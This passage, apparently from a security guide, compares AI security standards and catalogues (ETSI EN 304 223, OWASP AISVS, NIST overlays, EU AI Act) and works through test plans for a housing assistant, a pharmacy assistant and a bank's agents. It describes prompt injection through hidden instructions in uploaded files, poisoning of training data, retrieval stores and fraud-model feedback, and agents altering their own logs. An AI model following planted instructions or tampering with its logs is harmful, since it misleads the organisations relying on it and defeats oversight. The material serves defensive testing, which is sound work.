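| End of life | 13 Disposal | 2 | 0 | Developers or System Operators securely delete data when they retire a system |
| Total | | 49 | 23 | |

A supplier can truthfully claim to conform to EN 304 223 if it ignores a "should", but not if it ignores an applicable "shall". The distinction is especially important in the maintenance phase, where five of the eight provisions are only recommendations. For example, System Operators "shall" keep logs but only "should" analyse them for breaches and unexpected behaviour. The housing association could therefore store every conversation, never look at any of them, and still conform.

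ETSI requires developers to test a system before releasing it, but only recommends that they use independent testers, and it doesn't set a result the system must achieve. It requires a buyer to carry out due diligence on an outside provider, but only recommends that the buyer ensure the provider follows the standard.

None of the 72 provisions specifically prohibits passwords in hidden context, so the housing association would be wise to add its own clause on passwords. ETSI recommends that Developers log changes to system prompts, and separately requires an audit trail that covers how they manage prompts over time. An assessor would have to decide whether the required trail already includes the recommended log.

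Some of the requirements are also much easier to assess than others. Anyone with a web browser can check whether a company has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. An assessor can recalculate a hash. But Developers and System Operators have to ensure that their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", and ETSI does not specify how strong those attacks are or how often the system may fail. Taken literally, this requirement may be impossible for an LLM application to meet because of prompt injection. ETSI acknowledges elsewhere in the standard that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

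### How assessors would check conformity

ETSI refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating systems against the provisions of EN 304 223. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a post by the British technology trade association techUK, described the companion as still in development in January 2026. TS 104 216 is only an informative reference, so a supplier can claim conformity without following it. A separate implementation guide, TR 104 128, gives examples for the organisations that have to meet the provisions.

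ETSI has written a companion like this before, for its baseline standard for internet-connected consumer devices, which addresses basic faults such as easily guessed passwords. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* describes that companion, TS 103 701, a specification for checking devices against the standard. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security values the specification because it makes results comparable. Without an agreed method, one assessor of the housing assistant might accept a written test plan while another demanded the results of 300 attacks, and both could report that the assistant conformed.

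AI systems are also hard to audit because they change so often. If the assistant passes an assessment in March and the supplier replaces the underlying model in April, the March report no longer describes the system in use. EN 304 223 recommends, but does not require, that Developers repeat security testing after a major update. In January 2026, ETSI published TS 104 008, which sets out a method for automated, continuing assessment on the grounds that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient (ETSI, 2026). It is not specific to EN 304 223 and covers quality, transparency and governance as well as security.

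ETSI (2026) has also announced a technical report, TR 104 159, that will apply the principles to generative AI and include more prescriptive specifications where necessary. Its topics include confidentiality, deepfakes, misinformation and copyright.

### The OWASP AI Security Verification Standard

The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is a catalogue of 191 requirements that an assessor can test, modelled on OWASP's ASVS for web applications. Jim Manico founded the project. OWASP lists version 1.0 as the latest stable release, and work on version 1.01 has begun. OWASP locks each release, so a contract that cites version 1.0 will always refer to the same text.

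The 12 chapters cover training data, input validation, changes to models, infrastructure, access control, suppliers, model behaviour, memory and embeddings, agents, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), resistance to attack, and monitoring. OWASP leaves governance and risk assessment methods to other frameworks.

Each requirement has one of three levels:

- Level 1 is for every AI application, including internal tools that carry little risk.
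- Level 2 is for production systems, especially those that deal with customers, personal data or important decisions.
- Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other systems that have to withstand sophisticated attackers.

The housing assistant handles tenants' personal data, so Level 2 would be the natural target.

Requirement v1.0-C9.4.3 reads, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An agent uses these credentials to prove its identity to other systems, and rotating them means replacing them regularly so that stolen ones stop working. An assessor can compare the schedule with the dates of the last few replacements.

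The requirement sets no maximum interval for replacing credentials, so a supplier that replaced them every ten years would pass. A stolen credential remains valid for half the interval on average if theft is equally likely at any point in the cycle. That is 15 days with monthly rotation and about six months with yearly rotation. The requirement also doesn't name a responsible party, because it is written as a check for an assessor. A buyer should therefore use the contract to make the supplier responsible for rotation and to set a maximum interval.

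Other requirements are harder to interpret. Beard, in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, reports that the chapter on MCP includes screening tool responses for indirect prompt injection before they enter the model's context. An assessor can confirm that such a screen exists by sending a marked response through it, but a screen could pass this check and still miss half of all attacks. A useful assessment would therefore also report the attack success rate against it.

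OWASP's Research Wiki helps with such cases. For every requirement, it describes the threat, the evidence an assessor could collect, and gaps in the available tools. The parties would still have to agree in advance which evidence they will accept.

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is another published catalogue, aimed particularly at cloud services. The first version, from July 2025, has 243 control objectives in 18 domains and comes with a questionnaire in which suppliers explain how they meet them. Buyers can use the answers to compare suppliers quickly, but the answers are only the suppliers' own account until somebody checks them.

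### Texts still in draft

NIST is preparing control overlays for AI systems. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a general catalogue of security and privacy controls, which US federal agencies have to apply, and an overlay selects and adapts controls from it for a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes five overlays:

- adapting and using a generative assistant
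- using and fine-tuning a predictive system
- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for developers

The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS, until 20 October 2026. NIST renamed it after an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The overlays are not limited to unusually powerful systems, since the use cases still include ordinary predictive models.

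So far the project has produced a concept paper (August 2025) and a discussion outline of the predictive overlay (January 2026). NIST (2026) intends to include the outline's content in two reports, NISTIR 8605 and 8605A. Companies can use these papers to prepare, but they cannot conform to the overlay until NIST finishes it.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18282, a cybersecurity standard to support the AI Act. OWASP's AI Exchange contributed text to the draft.

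The publication status of ISO/IEC 27090 in late 2026 is less clear. OWASP calls it the global AI security standard, but that does not establish that ISO has published a final text. A buyer should check ISO's catalogue before naming it in a contract. Drafts carry a label such as DIS (draft international standard), while a published edition has a year after its number. Even the final edition will have limited use as an audit standard, because ISO designed it as guidance on threats to AI systems.

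### The EU AI Act and the presumption of conformity

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must also resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, the technical measures must address poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

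Article 15 gives no number or test for judging what is "appropriate", so a company that sells software for screening applicants might believe its defences are adequate while a regulator disagrees. Harmonised standards are meant to reduce this uncertainty.

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard that supports part of the law.
2. The standards bodies draft it, consult on it and approve it.
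3. The Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. A provider that follows the standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming its system meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

Authorities can still challenge the presumption with evidence. A provider may comply without following the standard, but it then has to justify its own solution. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so following a cybersecurity standard would not establish that a system was accurate.

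Harmonised standards can also determine who carries out the assessment. A provider of certain high-risk biometric systems may assess them itself if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, it needs an independent assessor, known as a notified body.

EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but that does not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Its entry in the Estonian standards catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no associated directive or regulation. Catalogue entries can be out of date, however, and the Official Journal is the authoritative source. A provider can still include its work on EN 304 223 in its evidence for Article 15, but authorities would not have to presume compliance from it.

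In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and Deu argue that the Act relies too heavily on procedures from older EU product laws. They think the resulting risk classification neglects risks specific to AI, and that several of the procedures may not suit AI systems. If they are right, a good cybersecurity standard would not be enough, because it could be applied badly or not at all under an unsuitable procedure.

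An amending law has postponed the Act's high-risk duties, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties for uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission proposed the delay partly because the harmonised standards were late. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has issued guidance on conformity assessment to help providers in the meantime, but it is not legally binding.

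### What the Cyber Resilience Act reaches

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already imposes one duty that affects AI software, and it falls on manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include software as well as devices. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer has had 24 hours to warn its national response team about a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems*). A fuller notification is due within 72 hours. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of global turnover. The Act's remaining provisions take effect on 11 December 2027.

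Constantin points out that the Act governs products, not how a company deploys an agent. Suppose the supplier of the housing assistant also sells a mobile app for it, and attackers use a flaw in the app to run their own code on tenants' phones. The supplier would have to report this. But if the housing association gives the assistant a credential that can cancel any tenant's repair, and an attacker manipulates it into cancelling 400 repairs, the reporting duty would probably not apply, because the association did not make the product and the fault is in the permissions it chose. Data protection law might still apply if the attacker also obtained personal data.

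A prompt injection attack that works against every customer of a product looks like a vulnerability in the product, but if the attack does harm only because one customer granted excessive permissions, it looks more like a deployment fault.

The duty to report a vulnerability also begins only when attackers exploit it, so it would not cover a flaw like EchoLeak, which researchers reported before any known attack. Reporting a vulnerability does not repair it, though it may help other organisations protect themselves sooner.

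### Whether audits check the wrong things

Critics object that auditable requirements favour whatever is easy to document. An assessor can inspect a policy, an inventory or a training record, but a model's resistance to a patient attacker leaves no such record. ETSI, for example, requires logs but does not require anyone to read them. HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies companies' security, lists checking that a policy exists as one of the steps for an AI requirement, though its assessors also examine how often a company applied the process.

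The objection matters most when a buyer compares scores. Suppose one supplier has every required policy, but its assistant can cancel any tenant's repair. A second supplier has no training records, but its assistant can only see and change the bookings of the tenant in the conversation. The first supplier would score higher in an audit of documents, even though the second supplier's assistant would be safer to use.

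Even people who work on standards and audits acknowledge that compliance has limits. Beard, who works for LRQA, a company that sells security assessments, warns that governance documents alone do not prove that controls work. ETSI reports that keynote speakers at its 2026 testing conference described regulatory compliance as only a baseline.

An awareness list gives a buyer nothing to enforce. If a housing association's contract says that the supplier "shall address the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications", the supplier can hold a meeting about prompt injection and claim to have complied. If the contract instead requires the supplier to replace agent credentials every 30 days, the association can ask for the replacement records and withhold payment when they are missing. Logs that nobody reads won't prevent an attack, but investigators can use them afterwards to find out which tenants it affected.

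The objection is much weaker when the evidence comes from a test, because a supplier cannot pass a test by producing policy documents. The housing association could require an assessor to log in as one tenant and send requests directly to the booking software to change other tenants' bookings. The software would have to refuse every request. Nobody can promise to block every prompt injection, so the contract could set a maximum attack success rate for an agreed number of attempts. The assessor should choose some of the attacks and keep them secret from the supplier.

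## How the documents differ and how practitioners choose among them

The main AI security documents differ in type, in the stages they cover, and in what a team has to show after using them.

| Document | Kind | Stage covered | Main readers | What a user has at the end | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10 | Awareness list | Training and the finished model | Machine learning engineers, application security staff | Topics to discuss | Draft 0.3, dated 2023 |
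| NIST AI 100-2 | Attack taxonomy | Training and deployment | Designers, evaluators, governance staff | Threats under agreed names | March 2025 edition |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Awareness list | The running application | Developers, architects, security teams | Priorities | 2026 edition, August 2026 |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Awareness list | Running agents | Security teams, AI engineers, governance staff | Priorities | December 2025 edition |
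| OWASP AI Testing Guide | Testing guide | Training data to running application | Developers, auditors, risk officers | Findings and suggested remedies | Version 1, November 2025 |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Reference with test procedures | The whole life of a system | Security, privacy, engineering and testing staff | Threats, controls and attack success rates | Under continuous revision |
| GenAI Red Teaming Guide | Testing guide | Generative systems, mostly in service | Red teams and their managers | Discoveries from open-ended attacks | January 2025 edition |
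| ETSI EN 304 223 | Requirements | Design to disposal | Developers, System Operators, Data Custodians | A record of provisions met | Version 2.1.1, December 2025 |
| OWASP AISVS | Verification standard | Training data to monitoring | Assessors and buyers | A record of requirements met and not met | Version 1.0 |

Seven of these nine documents come from OWASP, and the other two share contributors with it. Apostol Vassilev co-wrote the NIST taxonomy and reviewed OWASP's agentic list. John Sotiropoulos co-led that list and wrote the guide to the British code on which EN 304 223 is based. Agreement among the documents is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

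OWASP also gives its projects different standing. According to its *AI Security Overview*, the AI Exchange became a flagship project in March 2025, along with the GenAI Security Project, which publishes the LLM and agentic lists.

### What counts as a failure

In trustworthiness testing, a system fails when it lacks a property it should have, such as accuracy or equal treatment of customers. In deployed-application security, it fails when an attacker gains something through the running application, such as another customer's file. In training-time security, it fails when someone compromised the model before release, even if nobody has exploited the compromise yet.

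These definitions determine what a tester compares. To test for trustworthiness, the tester compares the system's behaviour with an agreed standard. To test a deployed application, the tester compares what an attacker can obtain with what the attacker is entitled to. To check for a compromised model, the tester needs a trusted record of what the data, code and parameters should have been. Many teams have no such record, especially if they downloaded the model.

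### One wrong number with three causes

Suppose a pharmacy chain has an assistant that answers questions about medicines. The manufacturer's leaflet for a cough syrup allows up to 4 doses a day, but the assistant tells a customer that the limit is 14. At least three events could produce this answer.

- **A tampered training set.** A contractor who prepared the fine-tuning examples changed 4 to 14 wherever they mentioned the syrup, and the model learned the wrong limit.
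- **A tampered retrieval store.** Somebody with access to the chain's product pages changed the number there, and the assistant repeated what it retrieved.
- **An honest error.** An employee mistyped the number while copying the leaflet onto the product page.

The table shows how much five of the documents would help with each cause. The entries are judgements based on the documents' contents, and the publishers have not tested the documents on such a case.

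| Document | Tampered training set | Tampered retrieval store | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Learning Security Top 10 | Covers it as data poisoning | Misses it, since the list does not cover RAG | Misses it |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Covers it as poisoning | Covers attackers who control what a model reads | Misses it, since the taxonomy covers only attacks |
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | Covers it as poisoning | Covers it as poisoning of stored data | Partly covers it as misinformation |
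| AI Exchange | Performance validation finds it if a test question asks about the dose | The test with edited documents can find the weakness | Performance validation finds it if the expected answer is right |
| AI Testing Guide | Has a test for poisoned training sets | Tests for embedding manipulation and indirect injection may help | The hallucination test probably misses it |

Trustworthiness testing misses this error, even though it should suit errors that involve no attacker, because a hallucination test usually compares an answer with the source the model received. Here the product page and the assistant both give 14, so the assistant passes. The tester would catch the mistake only if the expected answer came from another source, such as the manufacturer's original leaflet. OWASP's advice in the LLM list to check claims against authoritative sources fails in the same way if the chain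 treats its own product pages as authoritative.

Unintentional errors may also be more common than attacks. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) concludes that misuse and unreliable output are the main problems in practice, while academic research focuses on novel attacks. The paper promotes its own taxonomy as more complete than OWASP's and MITRE's, so its conclusion needs independent confirmation. If it is right, security lists are least useful for some of the most frequent failures.

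The pharmacy can narrow down the cause by checking the page the software retrieved. If the page shows 4 and the assistant still answers 14, the fault is probably in the model or the prompt. If the page shows 14, no test of the assistant can distinguish the attack from the typing mistake, because both produce the same file. The pharmacy would have to find out who edited the page and ask them why.

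The repairs also differ. Correcting the page fixes the wrong number in the store, and the chain then needs to restrict who can edit the page or add a second reader, depending on what caused the error. But a correction to the training examples has no effect until the developer retrains the model.

### Five questions, in order

A team can choose among the documents by answering five questions about its system. The order of the questions below does not come from any one publisher, but parts of it follow existing advice. For example, OWASP's AI Exchange has separate overviews for generative models that an organisation trains or fine-tunes and for those it uses unmodified.

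1. Who trains or fine-tunes the model? A team that does so needs the NIST taxonomy for threats and the AI Exchange for controls on data and development. A team that rents a finished model cannot run most training-time tests, so it should turn them into questions for the supplier.
2. What does the model read that an outsider could have written? If it reads text from strangers, the team needs the LLM list and the AI Exchange's tests for prompt injection and retrieval. If a predictive model reads numbers or images, the team needs the procedure for evasion.
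3. What can the system do without a person's approval? A team whose system can pay, delete, send or run anything should add the agentic list.
4. Whom do its errors harm? If people rely on its answers or are subject to its decisions, the team should choose tests of accuracy, bias or explanation from the AI Testing Guide. A tool that suggests names for internal meetings needs very few of them.
5. Who must be convinced, and by what evidence? Engineers need findings they can reproduce. A buyer may want AISVS requirements, cited by version and number, and a European customer may ask for conformity with EN 304 223.

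The first four questions are about the system, and the last is about its audience. A company that starts with the audience may collect everything a customer's questionnaire requires without noticing that its assistant obeys instructions in strangers' emails. Companies often have to start there because of contract deadlines, but they can still use the other four answers to decide which requirements deserve the most work.

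Companies may overlook insurers as an audience. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares catalogues of AI threats with insurance products and sorts the risks by whether policies expressly cover them, exclude them or do not mention them. A company that already records its risks under OWASP's headings could use such a comparison to look for gaps in its cover.

Most teams will need more than one kind of document. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) points out that the LLM list has no method for the whole life of a system, that MITRE ATLAS has no assessment workflow, and that the NIST AI Risk Management Framework deliberately avoids prescribing steps. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) adds that ATLAS relies on documented attacks and does not prescribe controls. Both works present their own frameworks, so they have a reason to stress such gaps, but these gaps follow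 from each document's purpose.

A team can connect a list to a procedure by turning each entry into tests. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends writing, for each entry, starting prompts, ways to vary them, a rule for deciding whether the system broke its policy, and a way to get violations fixed. It uses OWASP's material to decide what to attack and NIST's to run the programme and record the evidence.

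### A bank with three systems

Suppose a bank has a support assistant, a fraud classifier and a refund agent. The assistant and the agent use a language model that the bank rents from a supplier. The bank's own data scientists trained the classifier on past payments.

| | Support assistant | Fraud classifier | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains the model? | The supplier | The bank | The supplier |
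| What outside content does it read? | Customers' messages and uploaded files | Payment details that a fraudster can choose | Messages, uploaded files and the assistant's notes |
| What can it do alone? | Answer questions | Hold a payment for review | Refund bank charges of up to £100 |
| Whom do its errors harm? | Customers who act on wrong advice | Fraud victims, and customers whose payments it holds wrongly | The bank, and customers it wrongly refuses |
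| Who must be convinced? | The head of customer service and the bank's auditors | The fraud team and the auditors | The payments director and the auditors |
| Documents to start with | LLM list, AI Exchange, parts of the AI Testing Guide, AISVS | NIST taxonomy, AI Exchange, parts of the AI Testing Guide | LLM list, agentic list, AI Exchange, AISVS |

#### The support assistant

The bank should first run the law firm's permission check, in which a tester uses one customer's credentials to search the assistant's index for another customer's statements. The tester then uploads a bank statement containing a hidden instruction and checks whether the assistant follows it. To test accuracy, the tester asks the assistant 200 questions about charges and compares its answers with the signed price list, for the reason shown in the cough syrup example.

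The bank can leave out the Machine Learning Security Top 10 and the tests for poisoned training sets, because it has no access to the supplier's data. Like the credit union, it should record those tests as not done. It can also postpone the agentic list while the assistant only answers questions. AISVS Level 2 is useful for writing the supplier's contract.

None of these documents deals properly with a supplier that quietly changes the model. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, call the missing property service integrity. It requires that, for every input *x* in the customer's work,

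*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*(*x*)) ≤ ε

where *M* is the model in the contract, *S* is whatever actually answers, *D* measures the distance between their ranges of possible answers, and ε is the difference the customer will tolerate. The bill must also match the published price for the usage. A supplier that replaced the agreed model with a cheaper one at busy times could break the first condition, and one that overstated the number of tokens would break the second.

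Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations with their list of security goals and found that none covered service integrity from the customer's side. They also reviewed cryptographic and hardware protections against a dishonest provider, all of which need that provider's cooperation. The bank can use its contract to require notice of model changes, and it can repeat its 200 questions every week. The weekly test could reveal a large change in quality, but it would miss a substitute model that answered those questions equally well.

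#### The fraud classifier

The bank should first test the classifier for evasion. The tester takes 200 past frauds that the classifier catches and changes only what a fraudster controls, such as the amount, the time and the wording of the payment reference. If 50 of them pass as legitimate, a quarter of the known frauds were easy to disguise. The tester should see only what a real fraudster would see, which may be no more than whether the payment went through.

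The next test checks whether criminals can corrupt the classifier through customer feedback. When the bank holds a payment, it asks the customer whether it was genuine and uses the answer in the next round of training. A criminal who controls some accounts can therefore train the classifier to treat suspicious payments as normal. The data scientists can add 100, 500 and 2,000 false confirmations to a copy of the training data and measure how many more frauds the retrained model misses. A gang with 40 accounts that confirms 10 payments on each could supply 400. If the classifier deteriorates sharply at 300, the bank should limit how much any one account can contribute. If it stays accurate until 2,000, the bank can do other work first.

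The data scientists should also compare false alarms between groups of customers. Suppose the classifier wrongly holds 0.2% of payments in general but 0.6% of payments by customers who regularly send money abroad. The second group's payments are interrupted three times as often, even though no attacker has gained anything and nobody has tampered with the model. The content bias test in the AI Testing Guide is the natural starting point, although its chatbot versions need adapting to payment records.

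The bank can skip the LLM and agentic lists and all tests of prompts or hallucinations, because the classifier does not process instructions. It can postpone membership inference tests as long as outsiders see no confidence scores. It can still use the Machine Learning Security Top 10 as the agenda for an hour's discussion, with definitions from the NIST taxonomy.

#### The refund agent

OWASP AI Exchange recommends confirming that an agent's controls work under normal conditions before attacking them. Otherwise, testers can't tell whether an attack defeated a control or the control never worked. The bank should therefore start with a legitimate request for a £150 refund and check that the request reaches an employee.

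The tester then sends forbidden requests straight to the payment software, such as a second refund of the same charge or a refund to somebody else's account. Next, the tester plants an instruction in an uploaded file and traces whether it can trigger a refund. The tester also checks early on whether the agent can alter or suppress its own logs, because the bank would rely on them after a fraud.

The AI Exchange suggests deciding what to repair first by considering how much the agent can do alone, whether the effect lasts beyond one session, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it. A wrong refund to a customer's own account is fairly easy to recover. A false note that makes the agent approve every later request from that customer is more serious, even if the first refund was only £5.

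If the support assistant passes complaints to the agent, the bank should include the agentic entries on forged messages and cascading failures, even though it has only one agent. Suppose 20% of hidden instructions survive in the assistant's notes and the agent follows 10% of those it receives. Then 2% of attacks succeed, even though the assistant can take no action itself and the agent never reads the original message. The bank could miss this route if it chooses documents separately for each system, so it should also run at least one test from the customer's first message to the final payment.

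The three starting lists leave out EN 304 223 because it specifies few concrete results for a tester to check. The standard covers both predictive and generative AI, so the bank could add it if the auditors wanted one set of requirements for all three systems.

### Evidence on what organisations use

There is little published evidence on which documents organisations choose, and even less on whether the choice reduces harm. OWASP reports that people downloaded the 2026 LLM list more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, and that the GenAI Security Project has more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn. These figures measure reach, not how many organisations use the list, because someone may download it without opening it and one security team may download it several times.

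Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals. Those with a cybersecurity background were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning alone showed no such link. The sample is too small to describe the industry, since even if all 12 had given the same answer, the share of the industry that would give it could be as low as 78%. The survey's hypotheses also concern background, training and company policy rather than the choice of framework.

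Kakkad and colleagues also summarise earlier interview studies. One covered 28 organisations and found that most of their machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine learning systems. Another, with 72 participants, found low awareness of security and privacy threats. These studies suggest that many teams may not be choosing carefully among documents, though LLM applications have changed the field since then.

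*Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), combines 7,741 recommendations from 52 documents into a single framework of 258. This 30-to-1 reduction indicates a great deal of repetition, but it doesn't mean that 30 documents agreed on each point, since one document can repeat itself and a merged recommendation can lose detail.

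CSET's *Key Takeaways from “Harmonizing AI Guidance”* estimates that an organisation would otherwise need seven or more frameworks to cover the same topics. That figure applies to all of an organisation's technology, including physical security and staff training, so a team securing one assistant needs much less guidance.

*Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) lists five obstacles for organisations that try to use such guidance. There are too many documents, they come from scattered and sometimes conflicting sources, their language is hard to follow, they lack practical detail, and they give the same advice for very different uses. The paper credits OWASP's guides with connecting principles to practice but says that each covers only part of the subject. Its own solution draws on more than 1,200 further resources, which shows how hard it is to reduce the amount of guidance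 without leaving something out.

Other comparisons focus on agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats on a three-point scale. OWASP's agentic work scored highest, at 65.3%. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, as the published averages suggest, a framework that covered nothing would still score 33%. OWASP's 65.3%, an average of about 1.96, would then be slightly less than halfway from no coverage to full coverage.

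The ranking also depends on how Nguyen and colleagues chose the threats. They used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidates, and a single professional did the first expert review. They told the AI to look for threats specific to multi-agent systems, so older frameworks with other purposes were likely to score badly. The study is a reasonable source of ideas about what OWASP might have missed, but its percentages are a poor basis for choosing between two frameworks with similar scores.

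West, Hubbard and Friedman compared governance frameworks, including the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and Singapore's AI Verify, and reported a gap in research comparing technical controls. That gap matters because two documents can share a principle such as "secure the supply chain" but require very different work.

FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, provides one example of selection in its AI governance framework, which refers to outside documents. FINOS's *OWASP ML Security Top 10* lists only four of the ten machine learning entries: data poisoning, supply chain attacks, transfer learning attacks and output integrity. These would suit a bank that obtains models from suppliers, but FINOS gives no reason for the choice. The bank with the fraud classifier could not rely on this selection, because it omits input manipulation and model skewing, which the bank should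 test first.

### Reading a crosswalk as equivalence

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released on 1 September 2026, connects 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks. When one framework gets a new edition, volunteers may have to recheck up to 51 sets of links.

Entries linked in a crosswalk may overlap only partly, and a common mistake is to treat them as interchangeable. If the refund agent needs limited permissions, a check on each payment, a daily limit and separation of outside text to control prompt injection, a crosswalk could correctly link that risk to a clause on permissions in the company's existing framework. But the company could satisfy that clause completely and still lack the other three controls. Following a chain of crosswalks makes this worse, since each step may lose part of the original risk.

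Some mappings are based on analogy. *Agentic & ML Security*, from the Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning, pairs entries from OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications with machine learning "equivalents". It pairs "Injection" with "Artifact exploit injection", where artifacts are files such as saved models. A reader who took this pairing literally could secure the model files and never test for prompt injection.

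People also disagree about which category a flaw belongs in. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), two researchers independently sorted 100 security advisories into the categories of the 2025 LLM list. They could choose more than one category and used "miscellaneous" for flaws that fitted none. Their agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa and 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, two measures that correct for chance agreement in different ways and equal 1 when raters agree perfectly.

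An invented example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose a grid of 100 advisories and ten categories has 1,000 boxes, and two researchers each tick 95 of them but disagree on 42. They agree on about 96% of the boxes, mostly because both left them empty, which gives a kappa of about 0.76 and an AC1 of about 0.95. But each researcher left empty about a fifth of the boxes the other ticked. If two trained people differ this much on concrete flaws, a single link in a crosswalk is best read as an informed opinion.

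*MCP-38* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to the Model Context Protocol, merges two threats only if they have the same root cause and attack surface, and separates them if they work differently or need different remedies. The bank can apply this rule to any link it relies on by asking whether the fix for one entry would also fix the other.

### Other common errors

Treating a Top 10 as complete is probably the most familiar mistake, and OWASP has warned against it for its web list. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It examined security issues reported by developers of AI projects, and the most frequent was incompatibility between software components while a program was running. Developers also often used pickle, a file format that can execute hidden code when opened. The study argues that existing frameworks overlooked many such problems because they drew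 mainly on academic and white papers. It also found OWASP's advice to vet data and models hard to follow, since developers often cannot see inside either.

Practitioners should also ask anyone who claims to have tested "the whole Top 10" how they did it. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested simulated LLM applications by sending them requests, and covered five of the ten entries in the 2025 list. The other five depend on suppliers, training data, software that processes the output, the retrieval index, or whether an answer is true, and the simulated applications did not include those parts. A bank that buys an automated scan should therefore ask which entries the scanner can test.

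Old editions remain in use for months after their replacements appear. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), published in September, uses the 2025 LLM list. Zhou and colleagues also cite that edition, with an access date of 10 November 2026, more than three months after OWASP released the new one. Researchers often have to settle on their categories before starting work, and both studies give the edition's year, so readers can allow for the difference. A contract that gives only an entry's code, without the year, is riskier because eight of the ten entries now have different numbers.

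Teams also test the model when the application is at greater risk. Research may encourage this habit. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, 44.2% concerned whether a model behaves as intended. Service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability together made up 13.3%. The true imbalance may be larger, because Zhou and colleagues included only representative studies on model behaviour but tried to find every study on the neglected topics.

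The bank could make this error by sending 5,000 hostile prompts directly to the supplier's model and reporting that only 10 produced forbidden text. The supplier has probably run many similar tests, and the bank cannot change the model. Meanwhile, the support assistant's index might return one customer's statements to another in response to an ordinary question. A few hundred searches with different customers' credentials would reveal that fault, and the bank's own developers could fix it.
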